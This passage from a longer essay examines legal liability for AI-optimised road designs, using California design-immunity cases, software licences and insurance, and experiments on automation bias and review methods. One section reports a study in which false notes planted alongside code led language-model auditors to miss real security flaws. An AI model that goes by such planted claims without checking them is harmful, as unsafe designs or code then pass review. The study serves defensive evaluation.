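In California an agency can be liable for a dangerous condition of its property, meaning one that creates a substantial risk when people use the property with due care. Section 830.6 of the state's Government Code provides the immunity. As Brown (2001), in *Cornette v. Department of Transportation*, set out for a unanimous court, the agency must establish three things:

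1. The design caused the accident.
2. Someone with discretionary authority approved the design before construction.
3. Substantial evidence supports the reasonableness of the design.

A jury can decide disputed facts about causation and approval, but only a judge decides whether there is substantial evidence of reasonableness. This division is meant to stop juries from second-guessing decisions that officials have already made about the same risks. Instead of proving that a design was individually approved, an agency may show that it conforms to previously approved standards, but it can't do so if the AI departed from them.

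Grignon (1997) held in *Grenier v. City of Irwindale* that an agency needs only substantial evidence that its design was reasonable, even if the injured person presents conflicting evidence. One credible engineer's opinion can therefore defeat a claim that three other engineers support.

### When the approving official missed the problem

*Hampton v. County of San Diego* (2015), decided by the Supreme Court of California, is the closest case to one in which a reviewer misses an AI tool's error. Before dawn in November 2009, Randall Hampton turned left from a side road onto a rural two-lane road, collided with another car and suffered brain injuries. The county's drawings for the junction did not show a high embankment, covered in vegetation, that limited the view.

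The two sides disagreed about where to measure visibility. Hampton's experts measured from a point behind the edge of the road, where the view did not meet the county's standard. The view did meet it from farther forward. The county's expert said the standard let engineers measure from there on existing roads, because drivers could stop and then creep ahead.

Hampton argued that an engineer who does not know that a design departs from the standard cannot have exercised discretion in approving it. The court disagreed, holding that the approval element was met because a licensed engineer with authority to approve the plans had signed them. Whether he knew the standards or noticed the departure was relevant, if at all, to whether the design was reasonable.

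An official who signs the final plans for the bend without noticing the hidden sight-distance problem has therefore probably given the approval that the immunity requires. It should not matter that an optimiser, rather than a county engineer, introduced the departure from the standard. The agency would still need evidence that a reasonable official could have approved the design, and on this point the bend is harder to defend than Hampton's junction. Its sight distance is 103 metres where the standard requires 185, and measuring from a different point is unlikely to close that gap. An expert might instead cite low traffic, a record of slow speeds or the cost of cutting into the hillside.

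The official need not have thought of those reasons. But the court said that judges may consider how adequately the official deliberated when they assess reasonableness, so evidence that nobody looked at sight distance could still hurt the agency. *Hampton* does not show how much such evidence would matter, because the plaintiffs contested only the approval element in the Supreme Court. They had conceded causation and did not challenge the lower courts' finding that the design was reasonable.

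One way an agency could fail to prove approval is if nobody with authority gave it. Hanson Bridgett's *Public Entities Risk Losing Design Immunity Where They Fail to Present Evidence* (2014) describes *Martinez v. County of Ventura*, in which a motorcyclist became paraplegic after hitting an asphalt berm beside a raised drain. An appeal court reversed a jury verdict for the county because the county had not proved its immunity defence. Section 830.6 refers to approval by a legislative body, another body or an employee. An agency that let an AI checker release plans without an official's decision would have difficulty showing that any of these had approved the design.

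The second is that the approved plans did not contain the dangerous feature. In *Cameron v. State of California* (1972), drivers lost control on an unevenly banked curve of Highway 9. The plans showed the road's course and the height of its centreline but no banking, and the Supreme Court of California held that the state had not shown that the banking resulted from an approved design. If an agent changed a curve's banking after the official had signed, the agency could face the same problem, so it should be able to show which version of the model the official approved.

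The law is unsettled on whether an official who approves a design without opening it has exercised discretion. In *Hampton*, the court distinguished whether an official exercised discretion at all from how well they exercised it. An official who opened the plans and overlooked the barrier exercised discretion badly, but one who approved forty AI-generated drawings in a minute without opening any may not have exercised it. The signature might still be enough to show that the official exercised discretion, since the court wanted to avoid inquiries into what officials were thinking years earlier.

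New York's courts leave more room to ask whether an agency studied a plan adequately. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), which influenced California's law, New York's highest court wrote that an agency could be liable if a plan "was evolved without adequate study or lacked reasonable basis". California's court treats the adequacy of study as part of reasonableness, so an injured driver could argue more directly in New York that accepting an optimiser's output without reading it does not count as study.

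In *Substandard Designs and Better Technology*, lawyers advise agencies to document design choices in as much detail as practicable, particularly departures from standards. After *Hampton*, a California agency can prove approval without such a record, but keeping one is still useful. A record that an official knowingly accepted a shorter sight distance, and why, gives the judge evidence that the decision was reasonable.

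### How immunity ends, and when a warning is necessary

*Cornette* concerned a freeway built in 1964 without a median barrier. In 1992 another vehicle forced Stacy and Rodney Cornette's car across the median, where an oncoming vehicle hit it. They accepted that the original design had been reasonable, but traffic and cross-median crashes had increased since. Caltrans, the state's transport department, had decided in August 1990 to install a barrier, and finished it in January 1996.

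An agency loses immunity if a change in physical conditions has made the design dangerous, the agency had notice of the danger, and it had a reasonable time to fund and carry out repairs. If repairs are practically impossible or the agency lacks the money for them, it keeps the immunity as long as it reasonably attempts to warn people. Brown held that a jury should decide disputed facts about these points. The Cornettes said that Caltrans had notice by May 1989, which would have given it three years before the crash.

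Because the law requires a physical change, discovering an AI error would not by itself end the immunity for the design. Suppose that five years after the bend opens, the vendor announces that its optimiser never checked sight distance. The agency now knows more about the bend, but the road and its traffic may be the same as on opening day.

Design immunity can protect a public agency from liability for a road's design, but it does not automatically bar a claim that the agency failed to warn road users of a danger. The Supreme Court of California held this in *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes* (Groban, 2023). Jonathan Tansavatdi, a cyclist, died in 2016 after colliding with a long truck that turned right across his path. The city had left out the bike lane on that block to make room for parking, and the lower courts found that immunity covered this choice. His mother could still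 argue that the city should have warned cyclists.

The injured person must prove that the agency knew or should have known of the danger (actual or constructive notice). They must also prove that the danger was a concealed trap, one that a careful road user would neither see nor expect, and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in the injury. A stopped car behind a barrier could well count as a concealed trap. A sign with an advisory speed of 65 km/h would cost far less than moving the barrier, and drivers who obeyed it could stop within 103 metres.

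AI checkers could make notice easier to prove. If an agency runs one over its existing roads and an employee receives a report that flags the bend, the agency will find it hard to deny that it knew. A cautious agency lawyer might prefer not to run the checker, which would be bad for drivers. The agency is better protected if it runs the checker and has enough staff and money to deal with the results. Groban left open whether immunity also covers a warning decision that officials considered as part of the approved design, so it may help to record why a bend did or did not get a sign.

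### Licences, indemnities and caps

Contracts can determine which business bears a loss, and software vendors use them to pass most of the risk to their customers. The builder M.A. Mortenson underbid for a Seattle hospital by $1.95 million because its estimating software malfunctioned. ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* reports that the Washington Supreme Court upheld contract terms limiting the liability of the vendor, Timberline, for the resulting losses. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, even makers of custom software often limit their liability to the cost of replacing it, and most customers cannot negotiate better terms.

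A licence binds the vendor and its customer but not an injured driver, who can sue the vendor directly if state law allows a claim for defective software or ordinary negligence. HPAC notes that judges have not treated programmers as professionals, so programmers do not face malpractice claims as engineers do. At least one American court has nevertheless let a customer sue a computer supplier for ordinary negligence. In most cases the driver will find the engineering firm easier to sue, because its name is on the plans and its duty is clear. The firm may then be unable to recover more than the price of the program from the vendor.

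Engineers also try to cap what they owe their clients. In *Donatelli v. D.R. Strong*, described in the law firm Miller Nash's *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts*, a developer hired an engineering firm for an estimated fee of $33,150. The contract limited the engineering firm's liability to its fee, and the developer could have removed the limit for another $1,650. Miller Nash believes that, since the ruling, such limits no longer provide certainty about purely financial losses. If so, an engineer in Washington could owe a client more than the limit in their contract, but recover from a vendor only up to the vendor's limit.

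Road agencies commonly require their consultants to indemnify them, or cover their losses, for claims caused by the consultant's negligence. If design immunity protects the agency, the indemnity may cover little more than the agency's legal costs. If a driver wins because the agency put up no sign, the agency may try to recover the money from the consultant, who can reply that the agency controls its own signs.

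Clauses about AI are beginning to appear in these contracts. A few of the ACEC Research Institute's interviewees said some infrastructure owners now regulate acceptable uses of AI, confidentiality, disclosure or approval. A search found no published text of such a clause in a standard engineering contract. Complying may be difficult because vendors build AI into ordinary programs and, as ACEC warns, firms may not know it is there. A consultant who promised to use no AI could break the contract by accepting a software update. The agency could then have a claim for breach of contract, although the breach would not prove negligence in an injured driver's lawsuit.

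### What insurers may cover

Engineering firms buy professional liability insurance to cover claims that their negligence caused harm. Insurers have started to offer AI exclusions for other kinds of business insurance, but a search found no published wording from 2025 or 2026 that excludes AI from an engineer's professional liability policy. The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to reassess their cover as they use more AI, but it does not report what any insurer will pay for. To find out what is covered, a firm has to read its own policy, including the endorsements added at renewal.

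Renewals are important because these policies normally cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the engineer did the work. If a firm designed the bend in 2026 with full cover and faced a claim in 2032, the 2032 policy would apply, and by then the insurer could have excluded AI-generated work. Roads are particularly exposed because construction may take several years and the first serious crash may come several years after that. Some states bar claims against designers after a fixed number of years, which protects the firm but leaves a later victim with fewer people to sue.

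Cover would also depend on how broadly an exclusion was worded. An exclusion limited to text from a chat model might not apply to an alignment from an optimiser, but one for any loss "arising from" AI could be read to include a bend that an engineer redrew by hand from an AI suggestion. An engineer who kept a record of how the final geometry was reached could more easily argue that an exclusion did not apply.

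Insurance policies commonly exclude liability that a firm has only because it promised more than the law requires. If a firm guarantees an agency that its AI-assisted design contains no errors, it can owe money for a mistake that a competent engineer could have made. The insurer may refuse to cover that mistake, leaving the agency with a claim against a firm that cannot pay. A narrower promise to meet the standard of care and carry out specified checks may protect the agency better.

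### Dividing the cost of a crash on the bend

Suppose a private firm used an optimiser to design the 440-metre bend, its engineer sealed the final plans, a California agency approved them, and a driver later hit the stopped car. The table shows how the rules above might apply to each possible defendant. It is an interpretation of general principles, and the result could differ in another state.

| Defendant | Facts that would support liability | Facts that would help the defendant |
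|---|---|---|
| Engineer of record | Did not calculate the sight distance, although the plans showed the barrier | Made the check with competent care, or someone moved the barrier after the seal |
| Design firm | Employed the negligent engineer, or allowed too little time for checking | The engineer met the standard of care and the firm's procedures were sound |
| Road agency | No authorised approval, no reasonable basis for the design, or notice of a concealed trap without a warning | An authorised official approved a design that a reasonable official could have approved |
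| Software vendor | Claimed that the program checked sight distance, or knew of a defect and did not tell users | Stated clearly that the program did not check it |

A firm is normally liable if its engineer negligently misses an error, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. A licensed engineer can also be personally liable, but the firm's insurer usually pays. The firm might be at fault even if the engineer did everything possible in the time allowed, and internal messages about the schedule could then become the most important evidence.

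Suppose the driver's losses are $5 million, the agency is immune, and a jury attributes 60% of the fault to the firm, 20% to the vendor and 20% to the driver for speeding. If each defendant pays only its own share, the firm owes $3 million and the vendor $1 million. If the firm's insurance policy has a $2 million limit, the firm must find the other $1 million itself, and if it can't, the driver doesn't receive that money. In a state that lets the driver collect the full $4 million from either defendant, a large vendor could have to cover the firm's shortfall as well as its own share.

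An engineer's liability can depend more on who employs them than on what they did. Section 830.6 protects public agencies and their employees, but its text does not cover private consultants. If a county engineer had designed the same bend with the same program and missed the same fault, the engineer and the county could both be immune.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, after which public attention centred on the pilots' mistakes,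 although automation had left them with little practice at flying in such conditions and then handed them control in an emergency.

The law of road design could also shift blame onto the engineer who seals the drawings. The vendor chose which constraints the optimiser applies, but its licence limits what the firm can recover from it. The agency set the schedule and approved the plans, but it may be immune. The engineer remains fully exposed to liability.

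One reply is that the engineer could have refused to seal the design. Unlike the crew of Flight 447, an engineer has time to ask for the calculation before deciding. Licensing law gives engineers the authority to refuse in return for taking responsibility. On this view, an engineer who seals a design without checking how far drivers can see around a bend has made a choice, and it is fair that they pay for the consequences.

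This reply is strong against an engineer who knew the review was inadequate. It is weaker if the firm allowed three hours for nine hours of checking and would have given the job to a more compliant colleague if the engineer had refused. Refusing still has some value, because a written objection shows the firm knew of the problem and can shift much of the fault to those who set the schedule.

An engineer who checks a design carefully can still miss an error, as many diligent people did in the laboratory, and cannot refuse to seal the design because of a fault they haven't seen. Negligence law is less harsh on that engineer than Elish's argument might suggest, because an engineer who took ordinary care is not liable for missing a difficult error. But then the firm may owe nothing for that engineer's work either. If the agency is immune and the vendor disclosed the program's limits, the injured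 driver, who had no control over the design, will bear the loss.

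## Trials of measures that improve review

Researchers have tried several ways to make people check automated advice more carefully, with mixed results. Most of the trials gave students or online workers tasks that took minutes, and none of the trials described below recruited road engineers.

### Deciding before the AI answers

In psychology, a cognitive forcing function is anything that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields like medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

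Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one low in it. A simulated AI suggested replacements. It was right about three-quarters of the meals but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in the others. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make an initial choice that they could revise after seeing it.

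| Help from the AI | Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Identified it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing versions | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people identified the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. That gap may be due to chance, or forcing may lead people to reject some good advice.

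Even a small loss of this kind would matter in road design, where most values are correct. If 2% of the values in a design were wrong and the same changes applied, forcing would add about 0.4 right decisions per 100 values and lose about 5. But missed errors can do far more harm than false alarms, so the procedure makes most sense for the few values that affect safety. On that basis, Stein recommends that nuclear regulators have a qualified person assess safety-significant questions before seeing the AI's conclusion.

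The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. A 30-second delay would probably help a reviewer little, because they could answer an email while they wait. A reviewer who writes down an answer first can at least compare it with the design.

People handled wrong suggestions best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide for an agency choosing a review procedure. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures were especially ineffective for participants who don't enjoy demanding thought.

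### Second reviewers, warnings and training

Agencies often respond to a missed error by adding a reviewer or a warning. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that tested both. 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simulated flight, with an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

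On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction also had no effect, which suggests that notices in design software telling users to double-check its answers may not work either.

The students also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | False instructions followed, out of six |
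|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must verify, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Its members followed about a third fewer false instructions than the first group but missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in their published study of crews. The finding about teams comes from this work on crews, although Stein attributes it to the same researchers' accountability study.

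The second student was not an ideal checker, because only the pilot could respond to events and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A parallel NASA study used professional pilots, but always in pairs, so it could not show whether a second pilot helped. Still, road reviewers also have other work, and an agency cannot assume that a second signature halves the errors. An independent check is more likely to find something the first reviewer missed.

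The students in the third group heard about failures but did not practise with them. Stein reports that aviation training works better when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures, although some bias remains. He gives no figure for the improvement. A road agency could try this by giving reviewers an old optimiser design with a known fault, letting them approve or reject it, and then showing them what they missed. This should take less time than the 20-hour course the physicians in Pakistan had completed, and it would use the kind of drawing reviewers see in their work.

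### Making people feel accountable

Holding people accountable has produced inconsistent results. It reduced errors in the 2000 experiment described earlier, but made no significant difference when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, assigned accountability to professional pilots. The researchers found only in a later analysis that pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. That may be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

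*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. But in two experiments without automation, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) found that having to justify a judgement made people less confident but no more accurate.

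The engineer of record is already accountable by law, so reminding them of it may add little. It may help more to ask reviewers for something they can produce only by doing the check. For example, a reviewer can tick a box marked "sight distance reviewed" without checking anything, but needs to do a calculation to write "103 metres available, 185 required". This is an inference, and Hoffmann and colleagues' results are a reason to test it before requiring every reviewer to write long justifications.

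### Explanations that are quick to check

According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This may help explain why explanations had so little effect in the earlier clinical study and the bracket experiment. An engineer who reads three paragraphs on why a route passes north of a farm still has to study the ground to know whether the reasons are good.

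*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments with easier checks. One gave 264 people a suggested shortest path through a network, and the other gave 210 people suggested corrections to short texts. Participants received no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Fewer people accepted wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked even better.

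The network task resembles choosing a road alignment, because anyone can add up the distances along a suggested path, but it is hard to show that no shorter path exists.

For the bend, the most useful explanation would be a drawing of the driver's line of sight across the inside of the curve, showing where it meets the barrier, with the available and required sight distances printed beside it. A reviewer could see the problem in seconds. But someone would first have to program the software to calculate sight distance, and it could then also reject the bend automatically.

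### Seeded errors

Airport security has long used a form of seeding known as threat image projection. Software adds the image of a gun or another threat to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see threats more often, and managers learn how many each person finds. This is a plausible way to maintain attention when real threats are rare, but its use in airports does not prove that it makes screeners better at finding real weapons.

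Stein recommends periodic blind tests of nuclear reviewers, using inserted errors. He suggests that a fall in the detection rate, or in how often reviewers change the AI's output, could be an early sign of automation bias. He presents no trial of the method. A fall in changes is also an ambiguous sign, because reviewers should make fewer changes as the software improves.

Seeding can also estimate how many real errors remain. If an agency places *S* seeded errors, reviewers find *s* of them, and they also find *F* real errors, the estimated number of real errors is

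*E* = *F* × *S*/*s*

Suppose that over several designs, reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded errors and 7 real ones. If they detect real errors at the same 70% rate, the designs contained about 10, so about 3 remain. With only 20 seeded errors, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 86%, which would leave between about one and eight real errors.

The estimate is also valid only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught wrong digits much more often than errors that depended on definitions, so an agency that seeds only wrong digits will overestimate how well its reviewers find real errors. It should also seed faults like the barrier example, where each number is acceptable by itself.

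A wrong radius planted in a design file stays there until someone removes it, unlike a projected gun in baggage screening, which disappears from the screen. It is safer to plant errors in a copy of a finished project, give the list of errors to someone outside the review, and delete the copy afterwards. Reviewers then spend time on a design that nobody will build. If one review in ten is such a test, the agency needs about 11% more review time to review the same number of real designs.

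### Rule checks and human judgement

A conventional program can apply a coded rule to every curve more consistently than people can, and people have no reason to do this by hand when the rule is clear. Autodesk says that its own rule-based check of curve radii cannot handle conditional or nuanced requirements and misses anything that the standard implies but nobody has coded.

The bend passed because of this gap, which a firm could close with one more rule. The rule would calculate the clear offset from the radius and the sight distance and compare it with the distance to the nearest barrier. It would catch the same fault on any route if the designer had put the barrier on the right layer. It would still miss the junction that floods most springs, because only the maintenance crew knows about the flooding.

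People are most useful for finding faults of that second kind. When a reviewer finds one, the firm should consider whether a new rule could catch it next time. For instance, the firm could use the crew's knowledge of the flooding to mark a zone to avoid on the map. Over several years, reviewers could spend less time on table look-ups and more on the site.

A longer list of rules may also lead a reviewer to treat a clean result as proof that the design is safe. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a similar effect in a language model that looked for security flaws in 30 pairs of computer functions. The model classified 10 pairs correctly without help, but only five or six with a checklist of requirements, because it labelled more functions safe after working through the list. This was a small preliminary test of software, not people. Even so, a rule checker should print the checks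 it did not make next to those the design passed.

### When an AI checker shares the designer's assumptions

An AI checker adds protection only if it can detect errors that the design software makes. Suppose a design has two calculation slips, one error caused by a faulty ground model, and one caused by a list of constraints that omits sight distance. A checker that finds 80% of slips but uses the same ground model and list will find an average of 1.6 of the four errors, or 40%. Running more copies of it cannot raise that figure above 50%. A vendor that tests the checker only on slips can still truthfully advertise a detection rate of 80%.

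Design software can also pass assumptions to the checker in writing. In their main study, Liu and Gao gave language models code to audit together with notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. When a note falsely claimed that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

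Telling a model to treat the notes as claims to verify seemed to work at first but failed on new examples. One model's accuracy rose by 12 points when it tested each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes were wrong. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao planted false notes about code, so they did not measure how often a checker adopts a road designer's assumptions. Their results still suggest that a checker should calculate sight distance from the survey and the barrier's position before seeing a design agent's statement that "sight distance complies". The same precaution would help a human reviewer.

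### Green's objection and Samsami's number

An agency could adopt all these measures and still have reviewers who can't control the software. Samsami summarises an objection from Green's work, including *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Rules that require a person to review an algorithm's output often give the task to someone who lacks the information, time or standing to do it. The reviewer's presence gives the system legitimacy, although the reviewer does not really control it. On this view, requiring human review can be worse than useless, because it makes a poor tool easier to defend and adopt.

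The objection is strong when an agent hands over a finished design with no log, or when a manager will overrule any reviewer who delays the schedule. It is weaker for a road's geometry, since an engineer can recalculate a sight distance without knowing how the optimiser found the route. The practical response is to require the agency to show that review works before it relies on the tool. Reviewers would check designs from the tool that contain deliberately planted errors, in the time a real project allows. If they missed too many errors, the agency would have to give them more time, limit what the tool may design, or stop using the tool. Reviewers would also need the authority to reject a design without first finding a better one.

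Samsami wants organisations to put their comparison of review capacity and output in a form that an auditor can test. A simple version is

capacity ratio = *H* / (*N* × *h*)

where *H* is the reviewer hours available, *N* is the number of alternatives and *h* is the hours needed for a full check of each. A ratio below 1 means that nobody can check everything.

The ratio's weakness is that it depends on *h*, the assumed time per check. A manager with 40 reviewer hours and twenty alternatives could assume that a check takes two hours, report a ratio of 1 and change nothing. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance, and a target ratio could have the same effect. The agency should therefore set *h* from tests, for example as the time its reviewers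 need to find 80% of seeded errors.

### Three alternatives or twenty

Suppose a full check of one route takes 12 hours and one engineer has 40 hours available. The engineer can check three alternatives, which takes 36 hours. If the software adds seventeen more, which it may do overnight, checking all twenty takes 240 hours, or six working weeks, and the capacity ratio (hours available divided by hours needed) falls from 1.11 to 0.17.

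| Approach to twenty alternatives | Hours | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check all of them fully | 240 | A wrong ground level that affects every route, if the reviewer uses the optimiser's terrain |
| Check all of them in the time available | 40 | Almost anything that takes more than two hours to find |
| Check three at random | 36 | A fault in the route that the agency finally chooses |
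| Screen all by rules, then check the best three | 40, with an assumed 4 for screening | A fault in the rules that removes the safest route before anyone looks at it |

Spreading 40 hours over twenty routes is probably the worst choice, because each route gets only two hours. If 12 hours of work finds 80% of the errors in a route, the exponential model of checking time described earlier predicts that two hours finds only about 24%.

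Random sampling works better for finding out whether the software has a common fault. If half of the twenty routes share an error, a random sample of three has an 89% chance of including at least one affected route. But any particular route has only a 15% chance of being in the sample, so the agency must still fully check whichever route it selects.

Screening makes the best use of the reviewer's time, because nearly all of it goes to routes that could be built. But if no rule covers sight distance, ranking by cost may fill the shortlist with routes that have tight bends, and the full check might then reject all three. The agency should reserve some hours in case this happens, and to check one or two of the routes that the rules excluded.

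It could also ask the designer for only three alternatives. That would solve the capacity problem but lose some of the software's benefit, since Modera's preferred route was number twenty.

### Reviewing one alignment

Suppose the 440-metre bend is on one of the three shortlisted routes, and the agency has its usual 12 hours to check that route. The reviewer might spend the first two hours on the survey and the design criteria before opening the design. The reviewer would note that drivers need 185 metres to stop, that a bend near the minimum radius needs almost 10 metres clear on the inside, and that the side road and the flood-prone ground need attention.

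A conventional program then runs every coded rule and lists the checks it did not make. The reviewer opens the design and spends most of the remaining time on those checks and on the places noted beforehand. The reviewer should be less likely to overlook a barrier 3 metres from the centre of the lane, because that distance conflicts with a figure they have already written down.

For the last two hours, a second engineer checks only the features that could injure someone, working from the survey and without the first reviewer's comments. Each engineer records under their own name the values they calculated.

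Little of this procedure has direct support from trials on engineers:

| Measure | Nearest evidence from engineering | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Solnosky's students calculated by hand before comparing their results with the AI's, in a class exercise without a control group | That it helps licensed engineers over a review lasting hours |
| Show a quick visual check | Nandy and colleagues' participants, mostly students, gained nothing detectable from an example-based explanation | That a sight line on the plan would work better |
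| Use an independent second engineer | Stewart and Melchers combined a survey of practising engineers with simulation | That the benefit survives when software produced the design |
| Train with real failures | None among the studies above | That the benefit in aviation carries over to drawings |
| Measure review with seeded errors | None among the studies above | That testing reviewers also makes them more careful |

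The rule check needs less evidence about people because an engineer can test the program on designs with known faults. Deciding first on a few dangerous values has the best experimental support among the human measures, though the evidence comes from people choosing ingredients for a meal. An agency could easily test this measure by randomly assigning half of its next forty reviews to the new procedure, including copies seeded with faults in both halves, and comparing the detection rates and hours.
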